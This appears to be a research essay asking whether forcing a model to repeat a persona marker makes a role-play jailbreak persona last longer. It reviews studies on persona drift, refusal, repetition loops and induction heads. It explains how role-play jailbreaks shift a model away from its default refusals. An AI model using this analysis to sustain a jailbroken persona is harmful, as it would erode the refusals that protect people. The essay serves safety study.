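# Does forced self-repetition make a jailbroken persona last longer in language models?

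## The hypothesis and what it would take for it to be true

Large language models are programs that continue text. The ones behind chatbots have had extra training to answer as a helpful assistant and to decline some requests, such as for help with a serious crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally decline. Many jailbreaks use role-play, in which the user asks the model to write as a character who does not share the assistant's limits. Some of these have also told the model to label or restate its character in every reply.

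Forced self-repetition is an instruction that makes a model repeatedly write a persona marker, which is a fixed name, label or phrase tied to the persona. Harmless role-play prompts often include such an instruction too. For example, the prompt template in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026), a study of how well models use what they know about a character, requires every answer to start with the character's name and a colon. The hypothesis is that forced self-repetition keeps the model in character and gradually weakens its refusals over a long output. This is plausible because of how chat models generate text.

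### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model produces a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 of these steps, and the input to each step includes every token picked so far.

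A chat is the same procedure with some formatting around it. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain, the model receives a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and continues it from the point where the Assistant's turn begins. When the user writes back, the new message goes on the end and the whole dialogue goes in again, earlier replies included. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write this as

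$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reply in round $t$, $p$ is an instruction that assigns a persona, $h_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and replies, and $u_t$ is the user's new message. Together $p$, $h_{t-1}$ and $u_t$ make up the context, and it also grows by one token at a time while the model is writing. The model's weights, $\theta$, stay fixed throughout. So if something the model wrote in round 3 affects round 30, it does so by way of the context. A model that signs every reply with the same phrase has 29 copies of that phrase in its input when it starts on reply 30.

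A model's own earlier replies can affect what it does later. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using tasks such as coding and maths that users had revealed a piece at a time. They replayed the same user messages but replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". Final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.027 across 2,973 conversations. Cutting the replies also shortens the context, so on a smaller set they repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the original text. The gain was almost the same (0.069 with the short placeholder, 0.068 with the long one), so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length. But when they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, most replacements did not change the outcome.

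None of those tasks involved playing a character. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that errors and quirks of style can spread from one reply to the next when models condition on their own past replies. This finding is somewhat closer to the hypothesis, since a persona marker is a very simple quirk of style.

The parts of the model that carry information from old text to new text are its attention heads. A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a number of heads. At the current token $i$, a head computes a "query" vector $q_i$ and compares it with a "key" vector $k_j$ for every token $j$ up to that point. It turns the matches into weights:

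$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The head then multiplies a third set of vectors, the "values", by these weights and passes their sum to the rest of the network. Heads learn to match on different things during training. Some match on earlier occurrences of the current text, so they matter for repetition.

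A head's attention weights always sum to one, so any weight on a new token leaves less for the older ones. This is part of why the hypothesis is intuitively appealing. A persona instruction at the top of a long chat shares the weight with thousands of later tokens, while a marker from the latest reply is close by and has many duplicates. But this is only an intuition, because a head can still put most of its weight on a single distant token if the match is strong enough.

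### Personas and refusals

A persona is the character a model writes as, including its voice, traits and values. Models pick up a huge range of characters in the first phase of training, when they learn to predict text by and about people. Marks and colleagues compare the resulting model to an author, who must work out what each person in a story wants to write that person's next line. Post-training then makes one character, the Assistant persona, the default. The Assistant's behavior includes refusing harmful requests.

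In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of three open models and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" them to their default Assistant persona. When the researchers pushed that activity away from its usual Assistant-like state, the models more readily took on other identities. Models can also move away from the Assistant during a conversation without anyone intending it, which is one form of persona drift. A role-play jailbreak tries to cause this shift deliberately. If it works, the model adopts a jailbroken persona, a character under which it answers requests it would normally refuse.

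### Four links

For forced self-repetition to make a jailbroken persona last, and to wear down refusals as the output grows, four things have to be true:

1. Repeating the marker makes the model likelier to repeat it again.
2. The marker brings the rest of the character with it.
3. The character weakens refusal.
4. These effects grow faster than the persona fades.

The claim about copying is the easiest to believe, since models tend to repeat a text more readily as copies of it accumulate. But an instruction to write the marker in every reply already makes the model write it. A stronger tendency to copy therefore only matters if the instruction later becomes less effective, or if the tendency extends to something besides the marker.

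Whether it does extend is, I would say, the weakest point of the hypothesis on its face.

For a model that predicts text, a name is useful evidence about the speaker, because in a play script a character's name comes before lines in that character's voice. But a label that appears forty times in the same place may turn into boilerplate with no bearing on what follows. Repeating it could even weaken the persona. If the last twenty replies put the label next to ordinary assistant prose, the context is evidence that the two go together.

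The idea that character affects refusal has better support. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that, in two fairly small models, whether the model refuses depends on the persona represented inside it. However, Zhong and Li changed the models' internal activity directly, and a written name may have a much weaker effect. The character also has to be one who would help with crimes, and nothing about being a pirate or a marine biologist implies that.

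The marker would also have to work against a persona's tendency to fade. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play fictional characters for more than 100 rounds, and the characters faded toward the models' default while the models refused unsafe requests more often. A marker that only slowed the fading would still make a persona last longer. For refusals to keep weakening over a long output, the marker would have to more than cancel the fading.

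### Three things that can persist

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate and sign every reply "Captain Saltbeard". The first few replies are full of pirate talk. By the fortieth reply, when the user asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, the chatbot answers in ordinary assistant prose but still signs "Captain Saltbeard". When the user asks for something dangerous, it politely refuses and signs the refusal the same way.

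Whether the pirate persona persisted depends on the measure. Its signature marker appeared every time, but its voice and traits did not last, and the role-play never suppressed refusals. Someone counting only markers would therefore report a perfectly stable persona, while someone counting only refusals would report that the role-play had no effect. A model that kept talking like a pirate while refusing the dangerous request would be a different case.

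Real models can also take on a persona's name or voice and still refuse harmful requests. In *Personascope* (2026), a set of tests for how deeply a model adopts a character, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used several methods to get GPT-4.1 to play the villain Voldemort. The model's answers to "Who are you?" were nearly identical across methods, but its answers to a harmful question ranged from a standard refusal to advice in the villain's voice. Another model, with a persona called Thor, gave its name as Thor in 8 out of 8 samples. Under a stricter test it soon went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, and it refused all 40 harmful requests. GPT-4o thoroughly adopted the distinctive voice of a third persona, Spiral, but still refused all 40.

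These results also give the hypothesis some support. Berczi and colleagues found no case in which a model's behaviour shifted a lot without the model also adopting the character's identity. If this finding holds up, adopting the identity is necessary for the harmful shift but far from sufficient. It may not hold up, because most of their combinations of model, character and method rest on only eight samples per test.

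### Rival explanations

If a jailbroken persona with a marker outlasted the same persona without one, self-reinforcing repetition would be one explanation. Another is that the marker could act as a reminder by mentioning the character near the end of the context. In that case, any other text that did so would work equally well, no matter who wrote it or how many copies came before.

Reminders seem to work even when they don't accumulate in the context. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with ADHD and inserted persona text from outside at a few points in the conversation. Each insertion stayed in the context for only one reply. Reinserting the full persona description this way still cut the rate of drift by 35–38%. But the benefit may not come from the persona content. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of drift in long coding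 sessions, a short exchange with an identity reminder and a formatting example got models to follow strict formats more often, but so did a placebo with the same structure and no persona.

A marker that the model writes itself might differ from one that somebody else inserts. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models are more certain about the next token when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, even when all the models were playing pirates. The effect was near zero in the smallest models and largest in the biggest ones tested. But greater certainty isn't the same as staying in character, and certainty was highest when the model was reading its own text as the default Assistant.

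The other rival explanation is that a longer context may weaken refusal by itself and the marker has no effect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw refusals rise over 100 rounds, which counts against this, at least for conversations made up of interviews and everyday tasks. A long record of the model complying with harmful requests could have a different effect, but then the cause would be the record's content rather than its length. An experiment could test this explanation by comparing contexts of equal length with and without the marker, much as Li and colleagues did with their placeholder.

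### The state of direct evidence

No published experiment appears to have varied forced self-repetition alone and measured how long a jailbroken persona lasted. The closest experiment is in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), which studied business negotiations between AI agents. One model played a customer and another played a seller, and the customer often began to talk like the seller, typically after about seven turns. In one variant, every reply had to fill in two fields, first a short description of the agent's role and then the message. With this format, the agents lost their roles in only 9% of conversations.

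That is a form of forced self-repetition, and the personas lasted better with it. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but the evidence has large gaps. The structured format changed the shape of the replies as well as adding the role. The test left out Google's Gemini 2.5 models, one of which had the worst rates under the normal format. The roles were harmless, and nobody measured refusal. Each declaration of the role also came just before the message, so it could have steered that message even if the earlier copies had no effect.

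Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried adding identity text to an agent's own past messages every few turns, but this failed. One customer agent confirmed a room booking as if it were the hotel, then copied the heading and the line stating that it was a customer agent. Like the pirate with the wine stain, it still reproduced the marker after losing the persona.

Only one of these experiments varied the number of repetitions directly, and it used a different kind of text.

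An always-on agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul after a series of automated status checks. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) suspected that the repeated checks had gradually displaced the persona, and ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 of them. When Paul's description stayed in the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the top of the context), none of the 20 sessions failed. When the software supplied the description only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed, including all 10 with just one check.

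The number of repetitions made no difference to how often the agent failed. This is only limited evidence against a slow build-up, because the failure rate started at 10 out of 10 and could not rise. The repeated text was also a routine acknowledgement unrelated to Paul's character, so the experiment shows little about what a persona marker would do. In the sessions without the description, the share of final replies that contained only the acknowledgement fell from 5 in 10 after one check to 0 in 10 after fifteen, whereas simple copying would have raised it.

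## How repeated text becomes likelier to be repeated

Researchers first noticed self-reinforcement as a fault in early language models, which often got stuck repeating a single sentence. One model, describing a crater on the Moon, repeated a sentence about the crater's location until it reached its length limit. Such loops were most common under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. They were hard to explain as imitation of human writing, because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. The rate is about 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

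Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how earlier copies of a sentence affect the probability of the next copy. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen words. They repeated each one up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model assigned to each token. Because they supplied the copies instead of having the model write them, they could test sentences that the model would never have repeated by itself.

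For a set of sentences $D$, the average token probability over the $n$-th copy is

$$TP_n = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\frac{1}{L_s}\sum_{l=1}^{L_s} P_\theta\left(x_{n,l} \mid s^0, \dots, s^{n-1}, x_{n,1}, \dots, x_{n,l-1}\right)$$

Here $L_s$ is the number of tokens in sentence $s$, $s^0$ is its first appearance, and $x_{n,l}$ is the $l$-th token of its $n$-th repeat. $TP_0$ is therefore the tokens' average probability before any repetition. For "I love oranges", the calculation compares the probability of "oranges" after a single "I love" with its probability when one or more full copies of the sentence come first.

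One earlier copy of the text raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies almost always raised the average probability, until it levelled off. The probability rose faster for ordinary sentences than for random words. Xu and colleagues also sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher also ended higher. This helps explain why models got stuck on their own sentences in particular, since greedy decoding picks probable text and repetition raises the probability of such text the most.

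The effect is not limited to models like that one, which was small and was trained on little text by later standards. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found it at every size in two larger model families, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion to 65 billion). When they repeated "Answer is A" to the smallest LLaMA, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

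The two studies disagree about random words. Xu and colleagues found that repetition raised the probability of random word strings less than that of real sentences, while Yan and colleagues saw the probability of such strings rise from almost 0 to almost 1. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from model size and the amount of training text, which had grown from hundreds of millions of tokens to trillions. The amount of text seems the better explanation, because their smallest OPT model showed a strong effect despite having fewer parameters than Xu and colleagues' model. The later result is more relevant to persona markers, because an invented name or an odd catchphrase may be very improbable at first and repetition can still make it likely.

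### A marker with new text after it

In forced self-repetition, the marker recurs but the rest of each reply changes. Yan and colleagues came closer to this by keeping only a few tokens of a random sentence fixed and replacing the others with new random tokens each time. When two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from 0 to about 0.4 within several repetitions. It rose to only about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, and the length of the gap made little difference. Larger models showed stronger effects, especially for separated pairs.

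In another version, the researchers ended each sentence with the same phrase but put new random tokens before it. The phrase still became likelier with each repetition, and the increase was larger for longer phrases because each token in a phrase helps to predict the ones after it. This setup fairly closely resembles a persona marker. However, the random sentences were only 5 to 10 tokens long, while several hundred tokens may separate two copies of a marker in a chat.

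A test with real text gave a similar result. Yan and colleagues showed a model a series of maths problems, each with the line "Let's think step by step" between the question and the solution. The examples made the model much more likely to write that line after a new question. Almost all of the increase disappeared when the researchers also masked the line break just before it. A marker that opens every reply also comes right after the same formatting tokens, so the model should copy the marker itself well.

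The effect of copying on the rest of the reply is less clear. A marker can become linked to any word that keeps appearing alongside it. If Captain Saltbeard says "Arr" in every reply, his name and "Arr" will reinforce each other. But if each reply uses new words, there is no fixed pair to reinforce. And if several replies contain the same polite refusal, the marker becomes linked to the refusal.

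Yan and colleagues measured a link like this with multiple-choice questions. They gave LLaMA-65B worked examples and, whenever the right answer was D, inserted a harmless phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice" shortly before the answer. They also added the phrase to the test questions. With one worked example, accuracy rose from 59.7% without the phrase to 63.6% with it on questions whose answer was D, and fell from 63.7% to 61.2% on the others. So an irrelevant phrase can shift what a model writes shortly afterwards.

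The advantage did not grow with more examples and had fallen to about two points by the fifth. This does not fairly test accumulation, because only the examples with answer D contained the phrase. In a separate test, the researchers made D the right answer to every example, so "D" always came directly after "Answer:". Accuracy on D questions then rose from 58.7% after one example to 77.2% after five. The link that clearly strengthened was between adjacent tokens, whereas most words in a chatbot's reply are far from the marker.

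### The ceiling

If the model obeys the instruction to write the marker with probability $p$, then earlier copies of it can raise that probability by at most $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.99, the model would write the marker 29.7 times on average over 30 replies, and perfect self-reinforcement would add only 0.3. Xu and colleagues could observe large increases because nobody had asked their model to repeat anything.

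An instructed marker is probably close to this ceiling in most chat models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked small models to repeat text verbatim, and the models succeeded more than 90% of the time under default settings. On stricter copying tasks, two models succeeded in 126 and 120 of 160 attempts, so models of this size can still fall short of the ceiling. Repeating a short name at the start of a reply should be easier than most of those tasks.

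Repetition can keep raising a token's log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, after its probability has become almost flat, because log-odds have no upper limit. Chen and Wang repeated sentences up to 200 times in 11 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The median log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and more slowly after that, reaching between 6 (a probability of 0.998) and 18, depending on the model.

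The extra log-odds could matter if something later makes the marker less likely. Suppose a change of topic lowers the marker's log-odds by 5. A marker with a probability of 0.99 would fall to 0.40, but one that repetition had raised to 0.9999 would fall only to about 0.985. Repetition might therefore keep a marker appearing after the original instruction has lost much of its influence, even if the repetition made no visible difference before then.

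This would protect the marker, but the persona would last longer only if the copies also changed the probability of other words. That could happen through the links that Yan and colleagues measured, or because the model infers from the name what kind of character is speaking. One mention of the name might be enough for that inference, in which case the number of copies would matter little.

### What weakens a loop

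The simplest remedy is to sample tokens instead of always picking the most probable one (greedy decoding). In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) generated open-ended text with GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and counted the four-token sequences that recurred with a higher probability than before. These made up 37.8% of all four-token sequences under greedy decoding, 4.8% when sampling from the five most probable tokens, and 1.7% under top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold (here 0.95).

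Sampling gives a model chances to leave a loop, but the model still favours the repeated text. Chen and Wang express the probability that a loop lasts for at least $m$ more copies as a product:

$$P(T_k \ge m) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

Here $T_k$ is the number of further full copies the model produces once the context holds $k$ copies, and $Q_j$ is the probability of completing another copy after $j$ earlier ones. If every $Q_j$ is 0.9, a loop continues for at least ten more copies about 35% of the time. If self-reinforcement has raised every $Q_j$ to 0.999, it does so about 99% of the time.

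Top-p sampling can make a loop permanent. With a threshold of 0.9, the software discards all other tokens whenever one token has a probability of at least 0.9. Chen and Wang found that by the last ten copies, between 71% and 100% of their test texts, depending on the model, had no way out of the loop at any position. Without a cut-off, every text still had a way out.

Penalties work differently, by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared several of them on three chat models. They counted how often a new token extended an exact match of at least four tokens with earlier text:

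| Method | Steps that extended a match |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty (a fixed deduction for any token already used) | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty (a deduction that grows with each use) | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty (rescales the score of any token already used) | 8.3% |
| DRY (a deduction that grows with the length of the match) | 6.5% |

DRY, the method that Weidmann and colleagues propose, stops matching repeated text at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. They designed it this way to spare speaker labels and formatting, but it would also mostly spare a short persona marker. By Chen and Wang's formula, DRY's default settings subtract at most 2.45 from the score of any token in a five-token name on its own line, which would lower a token's probability from 0.999 to no less than about 0.988.

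Repetition penalties can also damage refusals. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports applying a strong penalty to one of Google's Gemma 4 chat models. After the model had used its standard refusal once, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". An experiment on persona markers would therefore need to keep penalty settings constant, since a penalty could disturb both the marker and the refusal.

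Training can go further and reverse the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificial texts in which one sentence repeats many times. For each token they set a target of

$$P_\theta(x_{n,l}) = \lambda \, P_\theta(x_{n-1,l})$$

and with $\lambda = 0.5$ this tells the model to halve the token's probability with every copy. Afterwards the probability of a repeated sentence fell as copies accumulated. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%. An older method, unlikelihood training, did even better on that count, at 0.05% in its strongest version. But when Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained with unlikelihood methods, the probabilities still climbed. A model can therefore rarely repeat itself in normal use and still be prone to self-reinforcement once repetition has begun.

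### Training data or network weights

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. Some blame repetition in the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reviews the main evidence for this view. In 2021, Fu and colleagues traced loops to words that tend to follow many other words. In 2023, Huayang Li and colleagues sorted texts by how repetitive they were, trained GPT-2 models on them, and found that the models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more.

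Copying also helps models predict ordinary text. Yan and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. They then trained small models to continue passages. Hiding the words that would come up again made the predictions worse than hiding the same number of random words. On this account, self-reinforcement is useful for ordinary text, and models also apply it to unusual texts, such as a hundred copies of one sentence.

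The rival view is that repetition comes from the trained network, especially from attention heads that copy earlier text. Vera Zúñiga tested 17 models by starting each from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly adding its top choice for the next token, while showing it only the last two tokens. The test counted how often each model ended up repeating a single token forever. This happened in 37% to 80% of runs for four Pythia models, but in at most 5% for three GPT-Neo models. Both families use the same general design, come from the same laboratory and learned from the same collection of text, so the training text alone cannot explain the difference.

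Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that the census cannot overturn experiments that changed the training data. The census also has little direct relevance to long chats, because adding just nine tokens of context at the start can completely change a model's result.

Lazaridis and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the weights. They stopped the smallest Gemma 4 model from looping on a set of prompts by reversing the effect of a single neuron, which they had found using those same prompts. On new prompts and random seeds, similar edits to four Gemma 4 models cut loops from 46 to 12 out of 384. But in some settings random edits worked about as well, and the neurons that seemed most important varied from one loop to the next. Changing the weights can therefore reduce loops, but these results don't identify a single cause.

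The two explanations are compatible. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through artificial graphs. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the probability of continuing a loop rose toward 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. So a small amount of repetitive data can teach a network to reinforce repetition, and networks may differ in how readily they learn it. A marker could therefore have a noticeable effect in one chat model and almost none in another.

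Pipis and colleagues also found that a model can keep making the same choice without its earlier choices reinforcing later ones. In a second version of the task, a model returned to the same junction several times and tended to take the same branch. The branch it ranked second also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, and earlier choices cannot have reinforced that branch because the model never took it. A persona might likewise last for thirty replies because the model's preferences are stable, and a test of forced self-repetition would have to rule this out.

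### Whether current chat models still loop

Language models do get stuck in repetitive loops, mainly on tasks that invite repetition. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 700 such tasks, including long division and logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5% to 7% of them and never looped on two ordinary benchmarks. Five open chat models looped on 18% to 25% of the tasks. Open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, looped on 15% to 62%.

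Newer models still have this problem. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations, and it looped in 7 of 8 attempts. In one attempt, it gave Volans for 41 of the 88 entries. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes an extra training stage to counter loops in all six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

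Language models fall into loops less often in ordinary prose than in structured formats such as tables and lists. Chen and Wang tested two small chat models and found loops in 0% and 7% of their prose outputs, compared with 21% and 16% of their structured outputs. Role-play is mostly prose, but requiring a label in every reply makes it a little more like a structured format.

Self-reinforcement can persist in models that rarely loop. In all 11 chat models that Chen and Wang tested, the median token of a repeated sentence had a probability above 0.9 after one earlier copy. Current models seem to avoid loops mostly because they seldom start repeating themselves, and an instruction to write a marker in every reply removes that protection for the marker.

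## The attention heads that copy earlier text

Much of the copying in language models depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked them to in-context learning, in which patterns in the context change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. If a persona marker changes later replies, it does so through in-context learning, so its effect may depend on what these heads can copy.

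### How an induction head finds the next token

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter is one token, C is a good guess for the next token because it followed B last time. But a head that matched the current B with the earlier B would retrieve only another B, not the C that followed it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe how two heads in different layers solve this problem:

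1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of C now holds a record that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B produces a query that matches keys with the record "B came before". Only C has that record, so C gets most of the attention weight.
3. The value vector at that position carries the identity of C, and this raises the score of C as the next token.

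Once the model has written C, the same steps lead to A, then B, then C again. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a model with two layers that contain only attention heads. The circuit is more complicated in larger models, though Barez and colleagues think the principle is the same.

To find induction heads in a model, researchers usually show it a list of $N$ random tokens twice in a row. They then measure how much attention each head pays to the token it would need to copy:

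$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Each term is the attention weight from a token's second appearance to the token that came right after its first appearance. A score of 1 means the head always puts its full weight on that token.

The circuit needs only one earlier copy, but a simplified calculation shows how more copies could help. Suppose a context has $n$ copies of a marker, and that the induction head matches each copy with strength $e^s$. Each copy comes with $L$ other tokens of strength 1, and everything before the first reply has a fixed total strength $F$. The copies' share of the attention is then

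$$W_n = \frac{n e^s}{n(e^s + L) + F}$$

$F$ can be large because models often give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect, known as an attention sink. With $s = 8$, $L = 300$ and $F = 10{,}000$, the copies' share is 22% for one copy, 56% for five and 82% for thirty, and it never exceeds 91%. I chose these values only for illustration, but the curve rises steeply and then levels off, like those found in experiments on repeated sentences.

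### What happens without the heads

An ablation switches off part of a network to see what that part contributes. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used ablations to test four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. They then measured the probability of the word that had come after it the first time, averaged over 5,000 shuffles. These are the results for the chat versions:

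| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 other heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.30% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Removing induction heads clearly reduced copying in three of the models. Llama did hardly any copying to begin with. Even Mistral gave the right word a probability of only about 4%, so a single earlier match in a long list has a weak effect.

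The same Llama model copied very well when Bajaj and colleagues made copying the task by giving it examples of a list of 14 letters followed by an exact copy. At each step, it recalled the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 of its induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. The results were noisier for larger ablations. In the Qwen chat model, removing 100 random heads hurt copying more (0.00) than removing 100 induction heads (0.25).

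In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) switched off the strongest induction head in each of several small models and compared the damage with that from switching off 24 random heads. Copying got significantly worse in three models, but the effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer often did as much damage or more. Feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, process each position separately after the attention heads have moved information between positions.

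Induction heads may matter more as a text gets longer. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 9% of the heads from models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary web text. The harm from removing induction heads grew with position across the 4,096-token context. They also removed "function-vector heads", which carry information about the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The harm from removing these mostly stopped growing after the early tokens, but it was greater than the harm from removing induction heads when the models had to learn a task from examples. Copying the next word and working out what kind of text to write therefore seem to depend on partly different heads.

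### Copying words and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept-level induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, a model's vocabulary might split "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Just before the model copies the word, token-level heads attend to "window" in the earlier text, while concept-level heads attend to "ane", where the model has information about the complete word.

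To find the concept-level heads, Feucht and colleagues copied a head's activity from a prompt where a multi-token word had appeared earlier into a prompt where it had not. They then checked whether this made the word's *second* token more likely, even though the model had not yet reached the first. If so, the head probably carries information about the whole word.

The researchers then ablated each kind of head in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the concept-level heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-level heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since it could use the remaining kind of head to do so. Two of the other models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia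 were less clear-cut.

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-level heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, Llama-2-7B paraphrased it. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop more compactly.

This suggests that token-level heads could reproduce a persona marker such as "Captain Saltbeard" exactly without copying anything about pirates. Concept-level heads are better candidates for spreading a character's manner, because they could carry the meaning of words such as "ship" or "captain" into new sentences. But manner also includes sentence length, bluntness and what the character is willing to do, and Feucht and colleagues tested none of these. Function-vector heads might carry an instruction-like summary such as "answer as a pirate", although the evidence for them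 also comes from simpler tasks.

The wording of the marker may affect which heads it engages. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined sentences that repeat an item, using the token-level heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7B. These heads were most active when the earlier wording matched exactly. A fixed label should therefore engage them strongly, while a description of the character that is reworded each time would have to rely more on its meaning. If repetition helps a persona only by spreading meaning, the reworded description could work better than the label.

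### Repetition neurons

Attention heads are not the only parts of a model that respond to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks that become more active once a text starts to loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron $n$, they computed

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

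where $a_n$ is its average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began and $\bar{a}_n$ is its average over the next 30. Only a small number of neurons had a large difference. In Gemma-2B, the top four also became steadily more active as the loop continued, which is what one would expect from a part of the network involved in self-reinforcement.

Switching off these neurons at the start of a loop prevented up to 25% of loops, or 35% with the best settings, so most loops must have other causes as well. Activating the neurons produced more loops, but activating random neurons also produced many. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then started repeating sentences from before the intervention. The neurons seem to promote copying in general, while something else determines which text the model copies.

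Induction heads are an obvious candidate for that role, but the link is uncertain. Hiraoka and Inui found that induction heads and repetition neurons were most common in some of the same layers in Gemma, but saw no strong alignment between them in Pythia or Llama. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the link more directly by removing them, separately and together, from Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to learn from ten examples to recognise patterns such as "X H X H". Removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered its recall of patterned items by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Removing 250 repetition neurons from the last layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points, and removing both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

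Doan and colleagues interpret this to mean that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. That is plausible, but the heads and neurons could produce the same result by contributing separately. The results of their test on 100 looping texts were also less clear. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the loops, but removing random heads also reduced them somewhat, and the loops came back when the researchers removed more induction heads.

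### Spontaneous and induced loops

A model can start a loop by itself or continue repetition already in its input. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared the two cases in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each one under greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases.

For each loop, Mahaut and Franzon made two prompts. The "natural" prompt was the original text up to the point where the loop began. The "induced" prompt was only the repeated passage, written twice. Both prompts led the model to produce the same loop, so a difference in output could not explain any difference inside the model.

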